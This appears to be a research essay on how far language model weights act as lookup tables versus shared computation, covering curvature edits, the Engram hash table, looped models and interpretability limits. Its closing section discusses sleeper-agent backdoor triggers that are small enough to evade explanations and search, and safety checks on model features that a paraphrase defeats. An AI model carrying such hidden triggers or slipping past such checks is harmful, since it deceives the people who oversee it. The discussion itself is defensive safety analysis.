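Editing the network's first and last MLP layers cut the share of random labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of the same images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned a general way to classify the mislabelled images, but the memorized labels had been overriding it.

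This is strong evidence that one set of matrices can hold memorized answers and general computation in separable directions. But each random label applies to a single image, so the memorized content is also as rare as possible. We can't tell from this experiment whether the edit finds stored answers specifically or anything that few examples use.

### Why the edited weights are not the memorized share

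The six edited matrices contain 3 × 2 × 4,096 × 11,008 = 270,532,608 weights, which is 3.7% of OLMo 2 7B's weights and 6.25% of its MLP weights. This does not show that memorized text takes up 3.7% of the model.

The edit removes only some of the patterns in these matrices, and the same weights also carry the patterns it keeps. Other parts of the model contribute to recitation too. Singular-value truncation reduced recitation just as much by changing layer 21, whose MLP matrices hold under 2% of the weights. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, two tests picked out different sets of attention heads, and removing either set greatly reduced recitation. A recited passage seems to depend on many parts of the model at once, so adding up their contributions would count the same passage several times.

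An edit can also stop a model from reciting a passage without removing the passage from its weights. When prompted with memorized text, the model edited with BalancedSubnet often repeated the word "measure" over and over, but most of the passage could still have been stored.

### Stored or merely rare

Average curvature measures how many tokens in a sample depend on a direction and how strongly, not whether the direction belongs to a table or an algorithm. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 texts require a certain procedure, 50 in every 10,000 require a certain fact, and the loss on each of those texts has a curvature of 10. The average curvature is then 0.002 for the procedure and 0.05 for the fact. An edit that removes everything below 0.01 would delete the procedure, which is an algorithm, and keep the fact, which is a table entry. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* accordingly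 associates low curvature with memorized content "and other rarely-used patterns".

The results for different kinds of fact support this reading. Accuracy at naming the person who runs a company fell by 78% of its original level, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city or a band's lead singer hardly changed. All of these facts are stored associations, so a method that picked out table entries in general should have lowered accuracy on all of them. The edited model could also still continue the preamble to the US Constitution, which it had probably seen far more often than most memorized passages. The evidence on frequency is indirect, however, because Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by a measurement from an earlier OLMo model that only roughly follows how often facts appear in text.

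How much deletion harms rare content depends on the method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that rarely active features survive ordinary weight pruning much better than frequently active ones. The curvature edit harms rare facts most because of how it ranks components.

Rare algorithms do exist in language models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, first analyzed a simple network that learns several tasks but has room for only a limited number of features. They proved that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as

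utility = frequency of the task × variance of the feature within that task

A feature with a variance of 1 in a task that makes up half of the examples has a utility of 0.5, while one with a variance of 4 in a task that makes up 1% of the examples has a utility of 0.04. The ranking doesn't depend on whether a feature helps to store something or to calculate it.

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with up to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, modular addition and comparing items in a hidden order. Each task used 100 arbitrary tokens, giving 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers trained the models on half the pairs and tested them on the rest. Examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The models learned the more frequent versions of the comparison task first, and larger models learned rarer versions that smaller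 ones didn't. With enough examples, the larger models also answered pairs they had never seen, so they had learned a rule.

Huang and colleagues didn't apply the curvature edit to these models. Doing so would be a direct test, because they know how often each rule appeared and can check whether the model generalizes. If the edit destroyed a rare rule along with rare facts, low curvature would indicate only narrow use.

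Directions with high average curvature are likely to serve many inputs, because a fact needed for only one text in a million can't produce a high average by itself. Low-curvature directions could hold obscure facts, rare procedures or exceptions to common rules, so the low-curvature share of a matrix can't be used to estimate how much of it is lookup table.

### How much curvature adds

Singular-value truncation worked nearly as well on recitation, although it uses no information about the loss. It writes a matrix as a sum of components ordered by size and deletes the smallest. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components may line up with the most common inputs, which would make the two rankings similar, but they didn't test this directly.

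The curvature edit had a clearer advantage over truncation in OLMo 2 1B and the image classifier. OLMo 2 1B completed 27.7% of the quotes after the curvature edit and 39.6% after truncation. In the image classifier, the curvature edit recovered the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, and truncation did so for 58.9%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the ranking, because the researchers used different layers and settings for each method in the larger language model. The benchmark comparison was between the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet, so it doesn't show whether truncation would spare logic in the same way.

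### Tests in other networks

There are few independent tests on language models. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project hosted on Hugging Face, provides code to repeat the edit on OLMo 2 1B, but the results it lists are those expected from the original paper.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea in networks small enough to avoid the K-FAC approximation. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the network still classified photographs almost as well but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff separated the two.

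In a second experiment, where 10% of the photographs had wrong labels, the result depended on which images the researchers used to calculate curvature. Correctly labelled images alone gave a clear separation in one of the later layers. A sample of the whole training set gave a much weaker separation, which broke down when the researchers edited all the layers together. A direction is therefore "widely used" only with respect to a particular sample. If Merullo and colleagues had measured curvature on arithmetic exercises instead of general text, the edit might have left arithmetic intact.

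Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. Training used a fixed set of rules. The transformers first became good at inferring new rules, then lost some of this ability as they memorized the set. Keeping only the high-curvature directions in one MLP layer recovered roughly half of the lost performance on new rules but made the transformers worse on the memorized ones. The same edit to an attention layer only reduced performance.

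Their mathematical model shows how such an edit can also remove something useful. Each example has r features that help to predict its label and d random numbers, each with a variance of 1, that act as a barcode for that example. With n examples, a useful feature becomes mixed up with the barcodes if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r))

With 100 barcode numbers and n − r = 400, this threshold is 1.5, so deleting the low-variance directions would also damage a useful feature with a variance of 1.2. Features that few examples use are especially at risk because they tend to have low variance across the whole dataset. The threshold falls with more data, reaching 1.1 when n − r = 10,000. Bernstein and colleagues caution that the separation may look different in larger models.

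Research on reinforcement learning also suggests that low-curvature directions hold more than stored content. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied training that rewards a model for answers a program can check, which improves its mathematics and programming. They found that this training mostly avoids changing the weights that contribute most to a matrix's largest singular components, and argue that it moves the model along low-curvature directions instead. Training only those weights gave the worst results, while training only small weights outside that group worked nearly as well as training all the weights. They identified these groups from the matrices themselves, not from the loss, so the weights that this training changes may not correspond to the directions that Merullo and colleagues deleted. If they do, deleting those directions would remove some of what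 a reasoning model gained from this training.

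## What happens when designers give a model a separate table

Pruning and curvature edits try to separate facts from procedures after training has mixed them in the same weights. Designers can also build the separation in from the start, by giving a model a lookup table beside its ordinary layers and testing how many parameters the table should get. At DeepSeek and Peking University, Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, ran this test with a table called Engram. (Cheng and colleagues renamed it Deep Sparse Embedding in the version they published in July 2026.)

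They start from the observation that ordinary transformers use several layers just to recognize a name, although a table could supply the same information in one step. In an analysis they cite of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector at the last token stands for a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana herself only at layer 6.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

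At each position in the text, Engram looks up the last two tokens as a pair and the last three as a triple. Before the lookup, it merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%. The remaining 99,000 or so can form 9.8 billion pairs and nearly 10¹⁵ triples, far too many for each to have its own row in the table.

Engram therefore calculates a row number from the token IDs with a fixed formula, called a hash. Suppose a table has seven rows, and the formula adds the first ID to three times the second and takes the remainder after division by 7. The pair (4, 5) gives 19, which leads to row 5, and the pair (2, 1) gives 5, which leads to the same row. A second table with a different formula can put the two pairs in different rows. If its formula adds twice the first ID to the second and again takes the remainder, (4, 5) leads to row 6 and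 (2, 1) to row 5. Engram uses eight formulas for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table, and joins the 16 rows into one long vector.

This vector depends only on the last few tokens, so it may not suit the rest of the text. A sequence that never occurred in training also gets rows, filled with whatever other sequences left there. Engram deals with both problems through a gate. One learned matrix turns the joined rows into a key k, and another turns them into a value v. The gate compares the key with h, the model's current vector, which already carries information from earlier in the text:

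gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Engram first rescales h and k to a standard size. When d is 2,560, and leaving aside learned scaling factors, the gate is 0.5 if h and k are perpendicular, 0.93 if the cosine of the angle between them is 0.05, and 0.07 if the cosine is −0.05. Engram multiplies v by the gate, makes a small adjustment using neighbouring positions, and adds the result to h. In sample texts, the gate opened at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way".

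### How large the table should be

Cheng and colleagues added Engram to mixtures of experts. The inactive parameters are the total minus the ones in use for a given token. The allocation ratio ρ is the share of these that goes to experts:

ρ = inactive parameters in experts / all inactive parameters

The ratio ρ is the share of a model's inactive parameters that go to experts, and the rest go to the table. One set of models had 9.9 billion parameters, of which 993 million were active, leaving 8.9 billion to divide. With ρ at 100%, the model had 99 experts and no table. Lowering ρ to 80% moved about 1.8 billion parameters from the experts to the table, while the total size and the computation per token stayed the same.

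As the table's share of the inactive parameters grew, the loss fell and then rose. It was 1.7248 without a table and lowest, at 1.7109, when the table had about 20% of those parameters. In a smaller set of models, with 5.7 billion parameters, the best share was again between 20% and 25%. The gain of 0.0139 means that the model gave the correct next token about 1.4% more probability, as a geometric average. A model that gave the table about 60% of the inactive parameters did roughly as well as one with no table, so adding a table helped across a wide range of shares.

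### What improved

Cheng and colleagues then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens. Two of them had 26.7 billion parameters each. One had 72 selectable experts per layer, while the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. A third model kept the 55 experts and enlarged the table to 18.5 billion parameters. All three used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

| Test | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
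|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

With the total size fixed, scores on the two most direct tests of recall improved less than scores on the reasoning tests. This fits the capacity experiments, though it is surprising for a lookup table. If a parameter holds about 2 bits whether it is in an expert or a table, moving parameters from experts to a table creates no extra room for facts. PopQA scores rose noticeably only when the larger table added 12.8 billion parameters.

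Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improved because the table replaces the early layers' work of assembling names and set phrases, leaving more layers for harder work. At the ends of names, the vectors at layer 5 of the model with the smaller table were most like those at about layer 12 of the model without one. The table also seems to free attention for distant text. When the researchers compared versions with equal loss before long-document training, accuracy at finding several items in a long document was 84.2% without the table and 97.0% with it. In a 12-layer test model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and less well at higher layers.

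Alibaba's Qwen team got a different result for placement. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a table at layer 25 gave the same loss as one at layer 2 (1.541) and nearly the same average score on nine tests (47.4 against 47.9). A table at layer 25 can't save the early layers any work, so that saving may be real in DeepSeek's models, but it can't be the only reason such tables help.

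### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues switched off the table's output in the trained model to see what the table held. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA lowest, but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge.

Other researchers have since repeated the test on two released models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026) and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of the models' tables to zero.

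| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters outside the table | 552 billion | 125 billion |
| Parameters in the table | 196 billion | 51 billion |
| Table's share of inactive parameters | 27% | 30% |
| Points lost on PopQA | 36.8 (about 70% of the score) | 12.9 (about 33%) |
| Points lost on TriviaQA | 14.4 | 9.7 |

The tables take up similar shares of the two models' parameters, but losing the table hurt recall far more in DeepSeek's model. How much a model's factual performance depends on its table is therefore a poor guide to the table's share of the parameters.

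The tables matter most for rare names. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one of its gates is 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The intact model correctly answers Anthony Burgess. When Chen and colleagues stored the tables' rows at about one bit per number, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist. This loss of precision lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter.

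The row for "Pianoplayers" might contain the author's name, or it might only identify the book, so that the experts can supply the author. Switching off the table would spoil the answer either way. The model also never trained without the table. The comparison model without a table scored almost as well on PopQA, so experts can store such facts when a model has no table. The test shows that recall in these models depends heavily on the table, but not that the table stores the facts they fail to recall when it is off.

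### Why the best size isn't the lookup share of an ordinary model

The best split on the U-shaped curve is the point at which moving another parameter in either direction stops helping. The experts that keep 75% to 80% of the inactive parameters still store facts, so the curve doesn't show that a language model is about one-fifth lookup table. If 60% of an ordinary model's weights held associations, the best share for a separate table might still be only 20%, because most of those associations might not fit in it.

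Engram's table can hold only what the last two or three tokens identify. "The capital of France" and "France's capital" lead to different rows, although they mean the same thing. A five-token name has no single row, only rows for the pairs and triples inside it. The table also returns the same rows for "Pianoplayers" whether someone asks for the author or the year of publication, and the gate can only make the resulting vector larger or smaller, so later layers have to pick out the right detail. When Cheng and colleagues added four-token sequences to a small table of 1.6 billion parameters, the loss got slightly worse, probably because the longer sequences left less room for shorter, more frequent ones.

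Other kinds of table would have different limits, and probably a different best size. Memory layers, which Cheng and colleagues review, put a large key-value store inside the model and read only a few of its entries for each token. Because the model searches with its current vector, two wordings of the same question could lead to the same entry. *Lngram* (2026) also calculates its addresses from the model's internal vectors, but it turns those vectors into short sequences of codes. With 256 possible codes, for instance, a table for pairs needs only 65,536 rows, so every pair can have its own row without collisions. In both designs, ordinary layers must compute the address before the lookup, so one can't attribute the answer to the table alone.

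The ratio also leaves out the active parameters. In the models with 9.9 billion parameters, 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters is 18% to 22% of all parameters. The active parameters include attention layers and the experts in use, which may also hold associations.

The best table size also depends on whether designers limit the total number of parameters. When Cheng and colleagues added larger and larger tables to a model of fixed size, up to about 13 billion extra parameters, the loss kept falling, so without such a limit the largest table they tried would be the best by that measure. Larger tables slow a model only a little in practice, because the row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory in advance. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters there slowed a model by at most 2.8%. The best size also depends on how designers test the model.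 The Qwen team found that the split with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest accuracy on other tests, and that enlarging the table kept lowering the loss after accuracy had levelled off.

### A table that the models stopped using

In one case the best table size appears to have been close to zero. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models called Metis-1.6 that were trained with tables for two- and three-token sequences. The larger model's table held 1.77 billion of its about 12 billion parameters. During training, the gates in both models closed almost completely, to averages between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the larger model's table changed its loss by less than 0.001.

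Vollmer suggests two reasons. The layers below the table had already combined neighbouring tokens, so the table had little to add. Each hash table also had only about 1.7 million rows for 805 billion tokens of training text, compared with about 16 million in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so many sequences had to share a row. The gate may also have contributed, because it depended on the model's current vector but not on the rows the table returned, and so couldn't let useful rows through while blocking bad ones. Vollmer didn't test these explanations separately, and an error in the training setup meant that the attention layers used an unintended optimizer. The result still shows that training doesn't always fill a table that designers provide.

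### More computation from the same weights

A table adds parameters with almost no extra computation, whereas looped models add computation with almost no extra parameters by reusing their layers. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* presents two looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. With four passes through their layers, they match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most of the benchmarks tested.

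The paper measured a storage capacity of 2 bits per parameter, both with and without looping. At that rate, the larger Ouro model can store 5.2 billion bits, while a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion. If most tests mainly measured how many facts a model has stored, the Ouro model probably couldn't match the 8-billion-parameter model on them, as it does. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models also trained on different data. But in separate controlled experiments, looping greatly improved performance on tasks that required combining facts.

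The order of the layers may explain this. To say where the author of *The Pianoplayers* was born, a model must first identify the author and then look up the birthplace. If the birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the link between the book and its author, the model runs that layer before it has identified the author. A second pass lets the model use the layer again, now with the author's name available.

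Ouro can also vary the number of passes. After each pass, an exit gate gives a probability of stopping, and the model stops once the cumulative probability reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first pass and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability after two passes is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Harder text can therefore get more computation from the same stored weights.

### Taking facts out of the weights

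Karpathy's cognitive core, a model that reasons well but holds few facts, would need a bigger change. In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) tried to produce one by making an existing model forget facts. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about 500 million parameters, and 15 facts about which country a city is in.

They trained the model to answer correctly when the prompt supplied the country, avoid the correct answer when it didn't, prevent a simple classifier from identifying the city from the model's vector at layer 20, and stay close to the original model's predictions. Afterwards, the model still answered every question correctly with the country in the prompt, but its recall without the country fell from 100% to 0%. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, which is chance for 15 cities.

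Peng and colleagues argue that forgetting may also have improved the model's reasoning, because it began to write out its answers to math problems under headings such as "Step 1". Their evidence is two sample answers from GSM8K, both to problems the original model had also solved, and they don't report a score on the test. The forgetting also couldn't have freed a useful amount of space. Picking a country from about 200 takes 7.6 bits, so 15 such facts contain about 115 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fill fewer than 60 of the model's 500 million parameters. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the change in style may come from other parts of the training, and that the facts may survive in other layers or in a form the classifier can't detect.

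Peng and colleagues also made a measurement that bears more directly on whether facts can be separated from other abilities. They compared the direction in which the weights would change to improve recall of the facts with the direction that would improve answers based on the prompt. The cosine between the two averaged 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees, so a small change to the weights that weakens recall of the facts should do little harm to answers based on the prompt. But two random directions among 500 million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.00004, so the two abilities overlap far more than unrelated ones would. The researchers didn't make the same comparison for mathematics.

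It should be easier to keep facts out of a model during training than to remove them later. In a limited-memory model, an outside database supplies facts during training, and the loss leaves out the tokens it supplies, so training doesn't reward the model for memorizing them. A hierarchical memory stores facts in a large bank of extra parameters, and a small model loads only the parameters relevant to the text. Neither design guarantees that the main model will contain no facts. A database can't cover everything in the training text, and the model can memorize what the database lacks. In a hierarchical memory, the bank also consists of learned parameters, so the facts move to another part of the weights, and the small model can still learn common facts.

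Metis-1.6 comes closer to a model that reasons better than it recalls. Its larger version ranked second of 30 models in mathematics, with 67.5% on the 2025 AIME competition, but did poorly on factual recall. It still has 10.2 billion parameters, enough to store about 20 billion bits. Vollmer wasn't trying to keep facts out, and the weak recall may simply reflect how little text the model trained on compared with its rivals.

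These experiments make a core with fewer facts look feasible. Looping improves the use of facts without storing more of them, and a model with its table switched off can still do well on reading tasks. But none of the experiments produced a model that reasoned well with few facts in its weights. Even the model that lost its Engram table kept 29% to 44% of its factual scores. Cheng and colleagues also trust its results less on mixed tasks such as reasoning, because switching off a table the model had always used can disrupt those tasks in other ways. A better test would train two models of the same size, keep most facts out of one, and give both the facts they needed in the prompt. If the model with fewer facts reasoned just as well on unfamiliar subjects, that would also answer Goedecke's objection that reasoning needs broad background knowledge.

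## What each answer would mean for explaining a whole model

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained network does in terms people can follow. How far they could get with a whole language model depends on how much of it is a lookup table, because a million unrelated facts can't fit on a page the way a rule that covers a million cases can.

### The argument from length

The argument for a limit is that a complete explanation of a model must let someone predict what the model will do without running it, and arbitrary facts can't be compressed. No rule gives the founding year of a library, for example, so an explanation of a store of such facts must be about as long as the store itself.

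A full list of the model's facts would be very long. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. A written entry needs roughly 50 bits: 30 to pick the subject out of a billion, 10 to pick one of a thousand relations, and 10 for the answer. The model could therefore hold at most about 280 million entries, if facts filled it completely, and reading them at one per second without a break would take nearly nine years. The 50 million facts assumed earlier would take about 19 months.

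*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats a faithful explanation as better when its description is shorter. A lookup table is the worst case by that standard, because even its best explanation is hardly shorter than the table itself.

### Explaining a phone book

The first premise is easy to doubt, because most people would say they understand a phone book without having memorized it. They know that it lists people by surname with a number on each line, and they know how to find a line. Explaining this takes a few sentences, however many lines the book has. It lets them predict that Ann's line will give a number, but not which number.

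The premise holds if explaining a model means predicting every answer, but fails if it means knowing how the model produces its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations that are causal and that evidence could prove wrong. A description of the phone book's format meets both conditions, since a badly sorted page would refute it. That description is enough for someone who wants to correct Ann's number, but someone who wants to know whether a certain number appears anywhere in the book has to read the entries.

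The second premise is mostly right, but some facts do predict others. Google DeepMind calls such cases "memorization with rules of thumb". If nearly all the blue points in a dataset are circles and nearly all the red ones are crosses, describing colour and shape together takes less space than describing them separately, though the description still has to list the exceptions.

The length of the explanation matters less if a machine reads it. *Scalable End to End Interpretability* proposes training specialized AI assistants to interpret other models. The 280 million entries would fit in 1.75 gigabytes, which a computer can search quickly, but extracting them from the weights is harder.

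### Reading entries that overlap

Multiplying the linear associative memory W by a key gives a value, as in the earlier example with capitals. One can also run the memory backwards, by multiplying its transpose by a value:

Wᵀvⱼ = Σᵢ kᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

If different values are perpendicular and have length 1, this gives the sum of all the keys stored with vⱼ. When the memory holds only France and Italy, running it backwards from Rome gives (0.6, 0.8), the key for Italy. Once it also holds Lazio, the result is (1.2, 0), the sum of the keys for Italy and Lazio. This vector points in the same direction as the key for France, although nobody stored Rome as the capital of France. Someone who tested each place on a list would find that the memory returns "Rome" for France, Italy and Lazio. No one could recover the two original keys from their sum alone. Larger matrices have much less cross-talk, but running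 them backwards from a value shared by many keys still gives only the sum of those keys.

An explanation may even have to be longer than the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between tokens, positions, and 4,096 features that stand in for the MLP neurons. These units are easier to read, but the rewritten version has about 331 million connections, because each pair of units needs its own number once the units no longer share the model's vector of 256 values.

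Some of these connections are only interference. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, but 99 million connections remained. Cutting the connections to roughly the original number of weights seriously damaged the model. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would give a shorter description, but nobody has found them.

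### "Fact Finding"

In a series of Google DeepMind posts called *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to decode, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B looks up which sport an athlete plays. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes, who all played baseball, basketball or American football.

The outline of the process was fairly clear. The first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. Five MLP layers, with a total of about 50,000 neurons, then turn the two names into a vector from which a linear formula can extract the sport. Later attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. A version of the lookup that used only the five MLP layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

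Establishing how those five layers do it was much harder. Google DeepMind first tested whether single neurons each recognize a full name. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each count as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and f turns negative numbers into zero, then a neuron that computes f(Michael + Jordan − 1) responds to Michael Jordan but not to Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

Three results counted against this idea:

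- Neurons that work independently shouldn't need the other MLP layers, but cutting the connections between layers hurt performance.
- A neuron that recognizes Michael Jordan should matter for every fact about him. Across nine such facts, the neurons that mattered for one had little to do with those that mattered for another, except for two facts that were both years.
- Some neurons did respond more to a full name than its two parts would explain. But typically only about 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron itself, and earlier layers had produced the rest.

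The second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a vector nearly perpendicular to the vectors for other names, and that later layers look up that vector. Scrambling would solve a problem like the one that forces a network to have separate entries for sums such as 6 + 9. A neuron that adds up evidence from first names and surnames can't respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

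The MLP layers do break up much of this additive structure. But the researchers could already partly predict the sport from the early layers, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Pure scrambling would have hidden the sport until the lookup began. A mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, but the researchers found it extremely hard to test.

One neuron did have a recognizable role. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and holding its activity at its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But even this neuron responded to the unrelated word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

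Google DeepMind argues that when a model purely memorizes facts, its intermediate steps have nothing general to represent. Many athletes are called George, but the name is little help in predicting their sport, and the features that determine the sport are specific to one athlete. Researchers can list the names and the sports, but a vector halfway through the lookup has no simpler meaning. The team therefore proposed treating the early MLP layers as a unit, much as researchers already treat the input embedding, and studying what the unit's output contains and how later layers use it.

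A choice among three sports takes 1.6 bits, so the answers for all 1,500 athletes come to about 2,400 bits, the size of 300 characters of plain text. Anyone could write out a table this short, but Nanda and colleagues couldn't explain how the neurons produce it. Treating the lookup as a unit avoids this problem, but they acknowledge that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact the unit supplies.

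*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to construct MLPs that store chosen facts. A complete explanation of such a layer consists of the construction method and the list of facts. For a large store, the list makes up nearly all of the explanation's length, as the argument from length predicts. Decoding a trained layer is harder than building such a store, because we aren't given the method the layer uses to store facts.

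### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures how much computation an explanation of a model saves in proving that the model reaches a certain accuracy. Running the model on every input always works and requires no understanding of the model. Someone who knows how the model works should be able to prove nearly as high an accuracy by checking fewer cases.

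Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The models attend about 3.4 times as much to each integer as to the next lower integer, then copy what they attend to.

This structure makes it unnecessary to check every input. For the input 12, 50, 7, 30, it is enough to check sequences that keep the largest number and the last one and contain at most one other number, such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. If the model gets all of these right, it must get the original right too. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the cases can share many calculations.

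| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The models' real accuracy is 99.92%, so the shorter proofs understate it. The weights contain small irregularities that hardly matter in practice, but a proof that doesn't examine them in detail has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, in which a good explanation allows more of both.

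In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said that the method compresses the record of running the model on every input, not the network itself. He expects this to work only to the extent that networks don't treat every input specially. A lookup table does treat every input specially. Even if we know the office directory's format, proving that all 10,000 extensions are correct requires checking 10,000 entries, and proving that 95% are correct requires checking 9,500.

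The distinction between the record and the network also makes the 331 million connections less discouraging. Gross points out that a larger network can be easier to follow if only a small part of it is active on each input, just as a person can quickly look up one name in a long phone book.

Gross doesn't expect compact proofs about large models unless developers change the models to make them easier to analyse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a set of learned features that describes many layers at once. In small language models, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model.

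### What coverage each view permits

Coverage is the share of a model that an explanation accounts for, and it depends on what one counts. In the imaginary network with an adder and a telephone directory, a full explanation of the adder would cover 60% of the weights, 95% of the behaviour and about 1% of the stored information.

If most of a language model's weights store associations, a short explanation can't cover most of the weights in detail. Suppose 80% of the weights store associations. Researchers could explain how the model forms a key, where it finds a match and how the answer reaches the output, but they would still have to list the associations stored in that 80%. A short explanation could cover a much larger share of the model's behaviour than of its weights, especially on questions where the prompt supplies the facts.

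If most weights hold shared computation, there is no such limit. In the modular addition network, for example, simple formulas accounted for most of the neurons. But a language model might have 10,000 small procedures for grammar, word senses and tone, and describing each in one page would fill twenty 500-page books. Finding the right description can also be difficult even when the rule is simple, as it was in the network that multiplied by adding exponents.

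If the weights don't divide into storage and computation, we can't say definitively what share of them an explanation covers, because the same weights belong to the explanations of many different answers. Researchers can still measure how much of the behaviour or loss an explanation accounts for on a stated set of inputs, though good coverage on those inputs wouldn't guarantee good coverage on others. For addition, the explanation would probably be of medium length and include a procedure for combining paths, a table of last digits and a collection of narrow rules.

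### Hidden triggers

Much of the table may not matter for safety. Nobody needs to know how a model stores a library's opening date to judge whether it will deceive people. Google DeepMind similarly expected most of the computation relevant to alignment to come after the early layers that look up names. Explaining the shared computation might therefore be enough for safety.

Hidden triggers are a serious objection to this. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a particular phrase or other cue appears, then does something harmful. The link between cue and response is a stored association that need not follow from anything else in the model, so an explanation of the shared computation alone could miss it.

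Such an entry could be tiny. Five tokens chosen at random from OLMo 2 7B's vocabulary take about 83 bits to store. At 2 bits per parameter, that is the capacity of 42 of the model's 7.3 billion weights. An explanation could cover more than 99.9999% of the weights, and every answer the model gives to ordinary text, and still miss the trigger. Testing every five-token sequence to find it would take some 300 million years, even at a billion tests per second.

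The harmful response may be easier to detect than the trigger. Writing a convincing lie or a subtle security flaw draws on skills that the model also uses elsewhere, so someone who understood those skills might notice the response as it began. This could help stop a model in use, but it wouldn't reveal the trigger beforehand. The trigger might also leave traces in the model's features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports an initial finding of significant interactions between features in sleeper agents.

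A proof could cover triggers because it applies to every input within its scope. Filan objected that average accuracy isn't the right measure when the concern is a rare disaster. Gross replied that his proofs already divide inputs into cases, so one can give dangerous cases more weight or require that no bad input exists. The proof strategy stays the same, but the guarantee may become much weaker.

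Explanations tested only on ordinary text don't offer this protection. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For one set of GPT-2 features, the average overlap across layers was equivalent to keeping about 11 of the 20. In one example, paraphrasing a request changed the leading features from pathogen growth to workplace culture, so a safety check based on those features would have let the request through. The model itself accounted for some of this instability, since single-word changes also altered its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

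### The case for partial explanations

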